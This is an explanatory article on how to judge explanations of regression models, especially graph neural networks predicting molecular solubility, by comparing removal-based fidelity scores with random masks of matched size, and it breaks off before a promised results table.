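# Random-mask baselines for judging explanations of regression models

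## Explanations as masks and fidelity as a change in output

A random-mask baseline is a reference score for judging explanations of regression models, which are machine-learning models that predict a quantity rather than a category. An explanation usually identifies the parts of the input that mattered most to a prediction. To test it, researchers remove those parts, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Because the output has no fixed maximum, the size of this change is hard to interpret on its own, so they compare it with the change from removing the same number of parts at random.

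### Predicting the solubility of a molecule

Drug developers want to know early how well a candidate compound dissolves in water, but measuring this for a large library is slow and expensive. Bhattacharya and Roy (2026), in *An Additive MLP-GNN Framework for Characterizing Chemical and Structural Contributions*, used AqSolDB, a collection of 9,982 compounds with measured solubilities, to train models that predict solubility. The models output log S, the logarithm of the solubility, so a difference of 1 means a tenfold difference in how much dissolves.

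Part of their model takes the molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each atom has a list of features, such as its atomic number and formal charge. A graph neural network processes this graph in layers, each of which recomputes every atom's numbers from that atom's own numbers and those of its neighbours. After the last layer, the network pools all the atoms into one summary and computes the prediction from that. Such networks are hard to explain because the repeated mixing spreads information from each atom through the graph, which makes it difficult to locate the atoms that mattered (Musiał, Zieliński and Danel, 2025, *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*).

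Explaining a single prediction here means marking atoms or bonds. In a typical case, *MolGraphBench* (2026) applied GNNExplainer to the small molecule 2-pentanone. GNNExplainer is a widely used method that searches for the edges and features that carry the most information about the prediction. The method highlighted the carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen), which raises solubility, and the water-repelling carbon tail, which lowers it.

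Such a marking is an explanation mask. A hard mask includes or excludes each part, while a soft mask gives each part a weight, usually between 0 and 1. The parts can be atoms, words, pixels, time steps or database columns.

An ordinary mask doesn't show whether the parts it highlights raise or lower the prediction. Teufel, Torresi and colleagues (2022), in *MEGAN*, regard this as a serious gap for regression. For example, large carbon structures generally lower solubility and polar groups raise it, but a single mask highlights both alike. Most methods produce one mask per prediction, while their network produces two, one for each direction.

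### The removal test

A simple model can show how the test works. Suppose an input has ten parts, and the model adds up their contributions: 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5, −1.5 and −2. The prediction is 3. The network of Musiał and colleagues similarly computes its prediction as a sum of contributions from molecular fragments, plus a constant. Suppose an explanation names the two parts that contribute 3 and 2.

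1. Run the model on the full input. The output is 3.
2. Overwrite the two named parts with a replacement value, a stand-in that should carry no information. In this example a replaced part contributes 0.
3. Run the same model again, without retraining it. The output is −2.
4. Subtract the second output from the first: 3 − (−2) = 5.

The result is the explanation's Fidelity+. A companion measure, Fidelity−, reverses the second step by keeping the named parts and overwriting everything else. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $x_{\setminus m}$ for the input with the parts in mask $m$ replaced, and $x_{m}$ for the input with only those parts kept. Then

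$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus m}), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-} = f(x) - f(x_{m}).$$

A good explanation has a large Fidelity+, meaning that removing the named parts changes the output a lot, and a small Fidelity−, meaning that the named parts alone nearly reproduce the output. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives both formulas for classifiers, where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, and averages them over a test set. It also gives a cruder version based on whether the predicted class is still correct, which has no direct counterpart in regression.

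With a classifier, one expects removal to lower the probability of the predicted class. A regression output can reasonably move either way, so one has to choose between the signed change, as in the formulas, and the absolute change, which drops the sign. Four masks of two parts show how much depends on this:

| Contributions of the named parts | Output after removal | Fidelity+ (signed) | Output with only these kept | Fidelity− (signed) |
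|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | −2 | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 and 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 and −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1.5 and −2 | 6.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | 6.5 |

The last mask selects two highly influential parts, and its signed Fidelity+ is negative because both lower the output. The mask with 3 and −2 selects two of the three most influential parts, but it changes the output by only 1 because their effects nearly cancel.

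Absolute Fidelity− is also a poor measure on its own when contributions have opposite signs. By this measure, the best mask in the table is the one with 3 and 0, which reproduces the prediction exactly even though one of its parts contributes nothing.

In this model the two signed scores always add up to 3, the original prediction, so the second score adds no information to the first. When parts interact, one score no longer determines the other. If either of two atoms alone would produce the full output, a mask containing just one of them gets a Fidelity− of zero, which is ideal, and a Fidelity+ of zero, which is what an irrelevant atom would get.

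The result also depends on the replacement value. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, set the named atoms' features to zero but keep the atoms, because deleting nodes would significantly alter the graph's structure. Teufel and colleagues object that zero can be an ordinary value for a feature. Most atoms have a formal charge of zero, for instance, so a zero there still gives the network information. Whatever the replacement value, the altered molecule may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

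### Other names for the same measurements

Research on text models uses the same two formulas under different names. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the supporting passages, calls the first measure comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency. "Sufficiency" is easy to misread because a lower score is better. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) applies both terms to graphs.

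Both vocabularies remain in use. *CID* (2025) reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency, while *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) reports Fidelity+ and Fidelity− for database columns and describes Fidelity− as a test of sufficiency. *Shapley in Context* (2026), on models of financial text, defines its "minus" score as the effect of removing the k least important features. Removing the k least important of n features leaves the n − k most important, so this score is Fidelity− with k counting the features removed instead of those kept.

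Image researchers tend to remove parts of an image step by step. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two curves for this in *RISE*. The deletion curve tracks the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed, most important first. A good explanation makes the probability drop sharply, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. They chose the starting image with some care, warning that an oval region pasted onto a plain background might lead a classifier to predict a balloon.

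Fidelity+ is one point on a deletion curve, expressed as a drop from the starting value. Fidelity− corresponds in the same way to a point on an insertion curve. Adding the most relevant parts first is equivalent to deleting the least relevant parts first, according to the online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

For a regression model, fidelity can rise and then fall as more features are removed, whereas *Shapley in Context* expects it to rise steadily. Deleting the ten parts of the example from the largest contribution to the smallest gives outputs of 3, 0, −2, −3, −3.5, −4, −4, −4, −3.5, −2 and 0. Fidelity+ therefore reaches its peak of 7 with five parts removed and is back to 3 when all ten are gone.

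### Mask size, sparsity and baseline

A fidelity score means little unless the mask's size is known. *Zorro* (2021) points out that, for classifiers, an explanation that selects the whole input achieves the maximum Fidelity+. The ten-part example shows that the whole input need not score highest in regression, but size still affects the score. In that example, the best single part scores 3, the best pair 5 and the best five 7. *FlowX* (2022) therefore compares methods only at similar sparsity.

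"Sparsity" has no settled meaning. Suppose a hard mask selects two parts out of ten. The 2020 survey describes sparsity as the fraction of features that the explanation selects, which would be 0.2, but its formula is one minus that fraction, which gives 0.8. Yuan and colleagues have the same mismatch between description and formula. Teufel and colleagues treat lower sparsity as better, so their figure is the share highlighted, 0.2. *PAGE* (2024) defines sparsity as the proportion of the input that the explanation covers, but then associates low sparsity with explanations closer to the full input, which fits only the opposite definition. Rathee and colleagues use the entropy of the mask weights, which measures how widely the weight is spread. The entropy is about 0.69 for this mask and would be the same for two parts out of a thousand.

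Writing mask size as k of n, such as "two of ten", avoids ambiguity. When the survey compares methods at a sparsity of 0.7, the masks include roughly three parts in ten.

A soft mask needs a cut-off before it has a definite size. The cut-off can be a threshold on the weights or a number k of highest-weighted parts to keep. DeYoung and colleagues keep the top k, and set k for each dataset to the average length of the passages that people marked. They also average the scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, so that the result depends less on any one choice. Graphs add a complication because some methods weight bonds rather than atoms. Yuan and colleagues count every atom that touches an important bond, whereas Rathee and colleagues split each bond's weight equally between its two atoms. These two rules can give different masks for the same explanation.

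"Baseline" causes similar confusion. DFKI's catalogue uses that heading for both random feature selections, which are a rival choice of which parts to remove, and all-zero inputs, which are inputs with their content blanked out. Many papers also use the word for any competing method. Here, the *replacement value* is what a removed part becomes: zero, an average, or a value from another data point. The *random baseline* is the fidelity of randomly drawn masks. Every random baseline depends on some replacement value, since the randomly chosen parts also have to be replaced with something.

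### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

The removal test is meant to measure faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They consider it dangerous to conflate the two, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

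Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier used the road to recognise the car, a faithful explanation highlights the road, but that explanation scores poorly on a test that measures agreement with a human-drawn box around the car.

Measurements of the two properties can also rank explanation methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues used the movie reviews in *ERASER* to compare attention weights, which the model computes internally, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered inputs. Attention agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, as area under the precision-recall curve), but removing the words that LIME picked changed the prediction more (0.187 against 0.129).

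Teufel and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's masks had high fidelity on the AqSolDB solubility dataset but showed no pattern a chemist would recognise, while their own two-mask network highlighted carbon structures and polar groups, consistent with textbook chemistry. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations in *Unifying VXAI*, stress that people cannot confidently tell whether an unexpected explanation comes from a faulty explanation method or a flawed model.

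Faithfulness is also separate from accuracy, as *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) states explicitly. Neither fidelity formula includes the measured solubility, so an explanation can be faithful even when the model's prediction for a molecule is badly wrong. In that case, the explanation identifies the atoms that led to the error.

Fidelity is a proxy, because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly and compare the mask with it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The removal test assumes that a model's response to a damaged input reveals what it relied on in the intact one.

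## Why a raw change in a regression output is hard to interpret

Suppose a classifier predicts a 0.9 probability that a compound is toxic, and removing the atoms in an explanation lowers it to 0.1. The drop, 0.8, is the explanation's fidelity. Teufel and colleagues point out that this is recognisably high for a classifier, because a probability can't exceed 1. Predicted solubility has no such maximum, so if removing the atoms changes log S by 0.8, the number alone doesn't show whether those atoms mattered most or whether removing almost any atoms would have had a similar effect.

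The largest possible drop in a predicted probability is known in advance, because a probability can't go below zero. A class predicted at 0.6 can fall by at most 0.6. In the ten-part additive model, the largest possible change is 7, but this is apparent only because the contributions are written out. To find the largest change for a neural network, one would have to try every mask, and a molecule with 30 atoms has more than a billion of them.

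### The unit and the spread of the target

In the ten-part model, removing the parts worth 3 and 2 changes the output by 5, while removing the parts worth 3 and −2 changes it by 1. If the output is a weight in kilograms, the same changes in grams are 5,000 and 1,000. This dependence on scale is less obvious for solubility. Log S uses base-10 logarithms, and switching to natural logarithms would multiply every change by about 2.3, turning 5 and 1 into 11.5 and 2.3.

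The first change is five times the second in any of these units, so raw changes can still rank masks of the same size for the same prediction. They are much less useful for judging a mask on its own, or for comparing results across datasets. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* includes four regression tasks:

- the number of patients in a clinical trial who suffer severe adverse events
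- the number of papers an author will publish in the next six months
- a Formula 1 driver's average finishing position over the next two months
- the number of events a person will agree to attend in the next week

A change of 2 means two patients in the first task and two papers in the second. Two patients could be negligible in a large trial, while two papers could be most of an author's output for half a year.

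Even with a fixed unit, the importance of a change depends on how much the target varies from case to case, which is usually summarised by the standard deviation. A change of 5 is large if the standard deviation is 1 and small if it is 50.

A wide spread in predictions also distorts the average change over a test set. Suppose removing the columns named in each explanation lowers one trial's prediction from 1,000 patients to 900, and another's from 5 to 0. The mean change is 52.5 patients, almost all of it from the first trial, even though that trial's prediction fell by only a tenth and the other's fell to zero.

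### The size of the mask

A larger mask can score higher simply because it removes more parts. In the ten-part model, masking the parts worth 2, 1 and 0.5 changes the output by 3.5, while masking only the most influential part, worth 3, changes it by 3.

The solubility results of Musiał and colleagues show how strong this effect can be. They scored explanations after removing up to 10%, 20% and 30% of a molecule's atoms. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient-based method, had a Fidelity+ of 1.11 at 10%, 2.59 at 20% and 3.37 at 30%. Deconvolution, a related method, had the lowest score at 10%, 0.41, but its score of 1.54 at 30% was higher than any method's score at 10%.

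Classification scores also grow with mask size, but their range is more limited. The same study included a task on classifying whether compounds block hERG, which matters for heart safety. Fidelity in that task was the share of molecules whose predicted class changed, so it could not exceed 1. For the fragment-based network that the study introduced, fidelity rose from 0.63 to 0.71 and then 0.78 as the mask grew.

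### Contributions that cancel

The mask with 3 and −2 scores only 1 because its two effects partly cancel. Removing the two parts worth 0.5 each also changes the output by 1. The effects of the parts worth 2 and −2 cancel completely, so removing both leaves the output at 3, just as removing the two parts worth 0 does. This test therefore can't distinguish two highly influential parts from two irrelevant ones when their effects cancel.

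Positive and negative contributions can cancel inside the model, and taking the absolute value of the change in output doesn't undo that. Absolute values do prevent a change of 5 for one molecule and −5 for another from averaging to zero.

Cancellation matters in practice because many targets have some causes that raise them and others that lower them, as polar groups and carbon structures do for solubility. Teufel and colleagues built an artificial dataset with this property from 5,000 random graphs with coloured nodes. Each red pattern adds a fixed amount to the target, and each blue pattern subtracts a fixed amount. A correct explanation includes both kinds of pattern. If a graph contains a red and a blue pattern with equal and opposite effects, removing everything in the correct explanation should leave the prediction roughly unchanged.

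An explanation that marks only one side avoids this penalty. In an example graph from the study, GNNExplainer highlighted only the pattern that raised the target. When the researchers trained their network on the correct explanations, its node masks scored 0.98 across the whole dataset for matching the known patterns, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GNNExplainer scored 0.70. Yet GNNExplainer had the higher fidelity, 0.78 against 0.53, even after the researchers subtracted the fidelity of random masks. Cancellation is a plausible reason, although the two methods explained different networks and their masks differed somewhat in size.

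The researchers avoid this problem by suppressing one of their network's two masks at a time, which removes each direction separately. They count the change as positive if the output moves in the expected direction and negative if it doesn't, then average the two results.

In the ten-part model, suppressing the part worth 3 lowers the output by 3, and suppressing the part worth −2 raises it by 2. These effects no longer cancel, and the explanation with these two parts scores 2.5. The explanation with 3 and 2 also scores 2.5, because one mask changes the output by 5 and the other is empty. But the method only works for explanations that state a direction, and the score is still in the units of the output.

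### What researchers currently do

One response is to leave regression out of the scoring. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library for graph neural networks, can generate explanations for regression models but does not score their fidelity. In version 2.5.1, *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* stops with the error "Fidelity not defined for 'regression' models". The library has since reached version 2.8.

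The restriction makes sense because the function checks whether the predicted class is the same before and after removal, and reports the share of cases in which it changes. A regression output almost never stays exactly the same, so without the restriction nearly every mask would get a Fidelity+ of 1, and a mask that changed log S by 0.001 would count as much as one that changed it by 5.

A related measure in the library, unfaithfulness, raised the same error in PyTorch Geometric 2.3.0. According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.faithfulness*, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence can't be applied to a single predicted number, because that number isn't a probability distribution.

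Musiał and colleagues score their solubility explanations, but they call the evaluation "more difficult" than for classification and put the results in an appendix. They describe their network's fidelity as reasonable compared with the other methods, but this is hard to judge from the scores. With 30% of atoms removed, the version they selected had a Fidelity+ of 0.91, the lowest of the methods compared. Its Fidelity− of 0.52 was by far the best, since every other method scored above 4.

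Both numbers would be low if the network reacted less to missing atoms than the network used for the other methods, and neither would then be much evidence of the quality of the explanations. Measuring how much each network's output changes when random atoms are removed would help to settle this. The researchers included random explanations in a survey in which chemists chose the most convincing explanation of a molecule's solubility, but the fidelity scores have no such control.

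The *Comparative Study* reports the absolute change in the output for both regression and classification. Its charts have a different maximum for each combination of task and model, so bars of equal height can represent very different changes. The absolute change is enough for the study's main purpose of comparing explanation methods on the same task.

But it leaves one finding ambiguous. When predicting adverse events, two methods ranked the columns differently, with a similarity of 0.68 where 1 is full agreement, but their fidelity scores were very close with a fifth of the columns selected. The paper's explanation is that different sets of columns can have the same predictive power. Most sets of that size might also have scored about the same, which would make the result much less interesting.

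### Dividing by a reference value

An obvious fix is to divide the change by another quantity in the same unit, such as the original prediction, the target's standard deviation or the model's typical error. Suppose that in the ten-part example the standard deviation is 2 and the typical error is 0.5.

| Change divided by | Parts worth 3 and 2 removed | Parts worth 3 and −2 removed |
|---|---|---|
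| Nothing | 5 | 1 |
| Original prediction (3) | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation (2) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical error (0.5) | 10 | 2 |

The results no longer depend on whether the output is in kilograms or grams. However, the first mask's score is still five times the second's in every row, so the division has not corrected for cancellation. It has not corrected for mask size either.

Dividing the change by the original prediction gives a percentage, which is easy to understand when zero has a clear meaning, as it does for a count of patients. This works badly for log S because its zero depends on the unit of solubility. A compound with a log S of −3 in moles per litre has a log S of 0 in millimoles per litre. If removing some atoms changes log S by 1.5, the change is half the size of the original prediction in moles per litre, but calculating the percentage in millimoles per litre would require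 dividing by zero. A prediction close to zero also makes a modest change look very large.

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, use this kind of division to audit explanations of models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. Their fidelity score, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

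$$F = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus m})|}{|f(x)|}.$$

Because the change is subtracted from 1, a high score means that removing the features made little difference. The paper instead treats a score near 1 as a sign that the features matter. It reports a score of 0.984 after removing the three features that LIME ranked highest for a neural network, and concludes that these features are genuinely important. By the formula, removing them changed the prediction by only 1.6% on average.

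The formula also has no lower limit when the output is unbounded. In the ten-part model, the mask with the parts worth 3 and 2 would score −0.67, and a mask with the two parts worth 0 would score a perfect 1.

The standard deviation is a better choice for log S because it doesn't depend on where zero is. It expresses the change relative to how much compounds normally differ. Musiał and colleagues standardised their solubility target before training, which has the same effect. If their fidelity scores are on that scale, Guided Backpropagation's 3.37 means removing 30% of the atoms moved the prediction by more than three standard deviations.

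The standard deviation describes real compounds, but a network can behave very differently when many atoms are blank. In the same experiments, keeping only the top 10% of atoms changed the output by more than 5 for all six of the older methods. With changes that large, 3.37 may be no better than an arbitrary choice of atoms would achieve.

Dividing a change in output by the model's error shows whether the change is large enough to matter in practice, given how imprecise the predictions already are. But it also makes a measure of faithfulness depend on accuracy. At the 10% mask size, Guided Backpropagation scored 1.11 and one version of the fragment-based network scored 1.12, which is practically a tie. The underlying networks had mean errors of 0.41 and 0.54, so dividing gives about 2.7 and 2.1. Guided Backpropagation then looks clearly better, but only because the network it explained was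 more accurate.

For a given prediction, none of the three divisors depends on which parts the explanation names, so dividing by any of them doesn't show how a different mask would have scored.

### Probabilities need a comparison with chance too

Even a probability scale doesn't show what score an uninformative explanation would get. Its maximum of 1 shows only how far a score is from the top. If removing any five atoms lowers a probability by about 0.8, an explanation whose five atoms produce the same drop is no better than a random choice.

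The audit by Ralinirina and colleagues, for example, uses classifiers that sort records into four levels of malnutrition. The paper describes their outputs as close to 0 or 1, so these are probabilities. For XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, fidelity was 0.620 after removing the three features that SHAP, a popular explanation method, ranked highest. It was still 0.620 after removing 5, 10, 41 and 82 of the 83 features. By the formula, the output changed by an average of 38% of its original value in every case. The results with LIME were nearly identical.

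The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, arguing that an overconfident model's output changes by roughly the same fraction whichever features are removed. But they only removed the features ranked highest, so they didn't test that claim. The flat scores are equally consistent with a very good explanation, in which the top three features contain everything the model responds to and the other 80 add nothing. Removing three features at random would help distinguish the two possibilities. A score near 0.62 would support the researchers' account, and a score near 1 would suggest that the top three features do matter more than the others.

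The hERG results of Musiał and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they kept only the top 10% of atoms and blanked the rest, the predicted class changed for 49% of molecules, a Fidelity− of 0.49. All six of the older methods got this score, even though their differing Fidelity+ scores show that they didn't all choose the same atoms. A likely reason is that the network assigns almost any molecule with nine-tenths of its atoms blank to the same class, which changes about half of the predictions. If so, any small mask would score 0.49, although that looks middling on a scale from 0 to 1.

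Regression and classification therefore differ only in degree. A probability has a fixed unit and a known maximum, and most regression outputs have neither. But many classifiers compute unbounded scores before converting them to probabilities, and some regression outputs are bounded, such as a Formula 1 driver's finishing position, which can't exceed the number of cars in the race. Teufel and colleagues consider fidelity generally adequate on its own for classification, which seems too generous given these results. Their remedy for regression, subtracting the fidelity of random masks of the same size, would also be useful for classifiers.

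## How a random mask with matched sparsity is built and used

The gap over chance, which Teufel and colleagues call relative fidelity, is an explanation's Fidelity+ minus the average Fidelity+ of random masks of the same size. Calculating it only requires repeating the removal test with randomly chosen parts instead of the ones in the explanation.

### The procedure

Suppose an explanation names k of an input's n parts.

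1. Calculate the explanation's Fidelity+ with the removal test.
2. Draw k of the n parts at random, with every set of k equally likely.
3. Overwrite those parts by the same replacement rule, run the model and calculate Fidelity+ for the random mask.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are R random scores, and average them.
5. Subtract that average from the explanation's score.

With $m$ for the explanation mask and $r_1, \dots, r_R$ for the random masks,

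$$\text{gap over chance} = \text{Fidelity}^{+}(m) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\text{Fidelity}^{+}(r_j).$$

A positive gap means that removing the named parts changed the output more than removing random sets of the same size did on average. An explanation method's score on a test set is the average gap across all inputs, with each gap calculated from that input's own random masks.

The ten-part model has only 45 possible pairs, so sampling is unnecessary. The pairs' absolute changes add up to 72, so the random mean is 1.6. The signed changes average 0.6.

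| Named parts | Absolute change | Gap over 1.6 | Signed change | Gap over 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 1.4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 3 and −2 | 1 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| −1.5 and −2 | 3.5 | 1.9 | −3.5 | −4.1 |
| 2 and −2 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The pair with 3 and 2 has the highest possible score, 3.4 above chance. By absolute change, the pair with 3 and −2 scores 0.6 below chance, because its values cancel more than those in most random pairs. By signed change, this pair scores slightly above chance, but the influential pair with −1.5 and −2 scores very low.

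When scoring absolute changes, one has to take the absolute value of each random change before averaging. Averaging first would give a reference of 0.6 instead of 1.6, which would make every explanation look one point better.

Random masks should be able to include the parts that the explanation named, because the reference is meant to show how well an uninformed choice would do, and such a choice sometimes picks important parts. Drawing only from the eight parts outside the pair with 3 and 2 would lower the random mean to 1.1 and inflate the gap from 3.4 to 3.9.

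### Replacement values and the number of masks

The replacement rule has to be the same for the explanation and the random masks, because otherwise the gap between their scores partly reflects the difference in rules. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) found that the rule can change which method scores best for image classifiers. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient scored best when pixels were replaced with the dataset's mean value, but SHAP scored best when they were replaced with random colours.

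The same replacement rule can produce different values for different columns. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* allows the replacement to depend on a column's type, with options such as inserting the mean or adding noise. A randomly drawn column then needs the replacement that suits its type.

Most inputs have too many possible masks to run them all. A molecule with 30 atoms has more than 14 million masks of nine atoms, so one has to use a sample, and the sample mean will be slightly off. In the ten-part model, the mean of ten random pairs typically differs from 1.6 by about 0.4, and the mean of a hundred differs by about 0.1. An error of 0.4 makes little difference to a gap of 3.4, but it could occasionally make a gap of −0.6 come out positive.

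Teufel and colleagues drew ten random masks per explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* used 100 random pixel orderings per image, with a 95% confidence interval around their mean. Ten masks are probably enough for an average over thousands of inputs, because the errors largely cancel, but they would be too few for a close comparison on a single molecule.

The number of model runs grows linearly with the number of random masks. Ten masks require 12 runs per input, or about 120,000 runs for the 9,982 compounds in AqSolDB. A hundred masks would require about a million runs.

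### Matching the size

Random masks are matched to the explanation's sparsity because larger masks tend to score higher, even when they are random. In the ten-part model, the average absolute change from a random mask is 1.1 for one part, 1.6 for two and 2.6 for eight. If an explanation names the parts worth 1 and 0.5, removing them changes the output by 1.5, slightly less than the average for a random pair. Compared with single random parts, the same explanation would appear to beat chance by 0.4, but only because it removes twice as many parts.

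A random mask with matched sparsity also helps when researchers can't set the size of an explanation's mask. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compared several methods by fidelity, but two of them, including the SubgraphX method of Yuan and colleagues, didn't rank edges. The researchers couldn't fully control the size of those explanations, so they had to select samples with similar sparsity. A random mask can be built to match the size of any explanation. However, gaps at very different sizes are not directly comparable, because a large mask can change the output more.

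A random mask should match the number of parts actually removed, which may differ from the number a researcher asked for. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) deals with networks in which one link can join several nodes. The researchers had every competing method select the same number of links, then discarded any pieces that weren't connected to the node whose prediction they were explaining. The competing methods often selected such pieces, so their final explanations differed in size. In a further experiment, the researchers controlled the final size directly. A random mask should also be matched on final size, because randomly chosen links are likely to be disconnected too, and discarding them would shrink the mask by a different amount.

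Cut-offs for soft masks cause a similar problem. One rule rescales the weights to between 0 and 1 and keeps those above 0.01. *Zorro* reports that GNNExplainer's weights are roughly normally distributed, so this rule keeps most of them and produces very large masks. The random masks must be just as large, so they overlap heavily with the explanation. In the ten-part model, any two masks of nine parts share at least eight. A gap near zero is then hard to interpret, because even an excellent ranking of the parts has almost no chance of producing a clear gap.

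### Reversing the subtraction for Fidelity−

For Fidelity−, the random masks decide which parts to keep. A smaller score is better, as in the definitions that *WOMBAT* (2026) uses for models built to detect known molecular patterns, so one subtracts the explanation's score from the random mean:

$$\text{gap for Fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\text{Fidelity}^{-}(r_j) - \text{Fidelity}^{-}(m).$$

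A positive gap again means better than chance. Keeping two random parts out of ten is the same as removing eight, so the random mean in the ten-part model is 2.6 by absolute change. The pair with 3 and 2 and the pair with 3 and −2 both have an absolute Fidelity− of 2, about 0.6 better than chance. The second pair was 0.6 worse than chance by Fidelity+.

Such disagreements also occur in real comparisons. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* gave edges random importance scores and compared the results with those of seven explanation methods at the same sparsity. In one of its datasets, BBBP, the task is to classify molecules by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. The results below are for two of the methods on this dataset, with about 30% of the input selected. The gaps are calculated from the published scores.

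| | Fidelity+ | Gap | Fidelity− | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 | | 0.22 | |
| SubgraphX | 0.45 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.23 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

SubgraphX clearly beats chance on both measures, while GNNExplainer is slightly worse than chance on one and slightly better on the other. The measures disagree more on BA-2Motifs, an artificial dataset in which each graph contains one of two patterns that determines its class. PGExplainer, another method that highlights edges, had a Fidelity+ of 0.11 there, against 0.49 for random importance, but it had the best Fidelity− of any method, 0.02 against 0.54. Anyone reporting only one of these gaps could have called the same explanations very bad or very good, depending on which gap they reported.

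### Soft masks

A soft mask can be randomized without a cut-off by shuffling its weights among the parts. Each shuffled mask has the same total weight, largest weight and spread as the explanation, and only the assignment of weights to parts is random.

Suppose that removing a part with weight 0.9 takes away 90% of its contribution. In the ten-part model, an explanation gives a weight of 0.9 to the part worth 3, 0.6 to the part worth 2 and zero to the rest. Its signed Fidelity+ is 2.7 + 1.2 = 3.9. Shuffled versions of the mask average 0.45, so the gap is 3.45. Drawing ten new random weights between 0 and 1 would be a poor substitute for shuffling, because they would add up to about 5 instead of 1.5. These masks would remove over three times as much, which would raise the average signed Fidelity+ to 1.5 and cut the gap to 2.4.

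Shuffling also deals with a problem that Rathee and colleagues point out. A mask that spreads its weight evenly can score well on faithfulness because it effectively uses the complete input as the explanation. If all ten parts have a weight of 0.5, removal halves every contribution and lowers the output from 3 to 1.5. Shuffling equal weights changes nothing, so every random mask also scores 1.5 and the gap is zero, even though 1.5 might look like a reasonable score by itself.

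### Atoms and bonds

Some graph explanations mark both nodes and edges, and a random mask should match the number of each. If an explanation of a molecule with 12 atoms and 13 bonds marks four atoms and two bonds, the random mask should also mark four atoms and two bonds. Drawing any six items from the combined list of 25 would give about three of each on average. Blanking an atom and deleting a bond disturb a graph network in different ways, so the explanation's score and the random mask's score would then differ even if the explanation were no better than chance.

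If researchers convert a bond mask to an atom mask before removing anything, the random mask and the explanation have to contain the same number of atoms after the conversion. Yuan and colleagues count every atom that touches an important bond. Five bonds in a chain touch six atoms, but five scattered bonds can touch ten. A random mask with the same number of bonds as the explanation could therefore blank far more atoms. Drawing the random atoms directly makes the counts match, though scattered atoms may still affect the network differently from a connected group.

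*FlowX* explains predictions by message flows, the routes by which information passes from node to node through a network's layers. A single flow can't be removed on its own, because the smallest removable piece is a connection between two nodes in one layer, and removing it also removes every flow that passes through it. It is therefore better to match a random mask to the explanation by the number of connections removed than by the number of flows named.

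### Earlier comparisons with random choices

Before Teufel and colleagues used this comparison, Samek and colleagues (2015) applied it to image classifiers in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They divided images into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced up to 100 of them with random values, starting with the most important. They then averaged the drop in the classifier's score over all the steps and plotted it relative to the result for the same number of squares replaced in the same way but in random order.

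Comparison with a random order showed that sensitivity maps, which rank pixels by how strongly small changes affect the output, did worse than random on one set of photographs. With the same classifier and a different set, they did better than random, at least in the first steps. The gaps were also much smaller for cluttered scenes than for pictures of objects. The researchers' explanation is that a cluttered scene has evidence almost everywhere, so a random square often removes some of it.

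### Relative fidelity in the MEGAN paper

Teufel and colleagues applied the comparison to regression on graphs in a paper posted in November 2022 and published in a conference volume in 2023. Their network, MEGAN, computes its explanation while making the prediction. They call each of its masks a channel. They tested a two-channel version, a single-channel version that gives an ordinary mask, and a supervised single-channel version trained on the correct explanations as well as the correct predictions.

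The main test used RbMotifs, the artificial dataset with red and blue patterns. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (Teufel and Friederich, 2024), which used a 10,000-graph version, gives the values of two blue patterns. A triangle contributes −1 and a star −2, and a graph with both gets −3 from them. So the dataset is like a larger version of the ten-part model, with known contributions that add up.

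For every explanation, the researchers drew ten random masks with the same sparsity, averaged their fidelity and subtracted it from the explanation's. They ran the experiment 25 times and obtained these averages:

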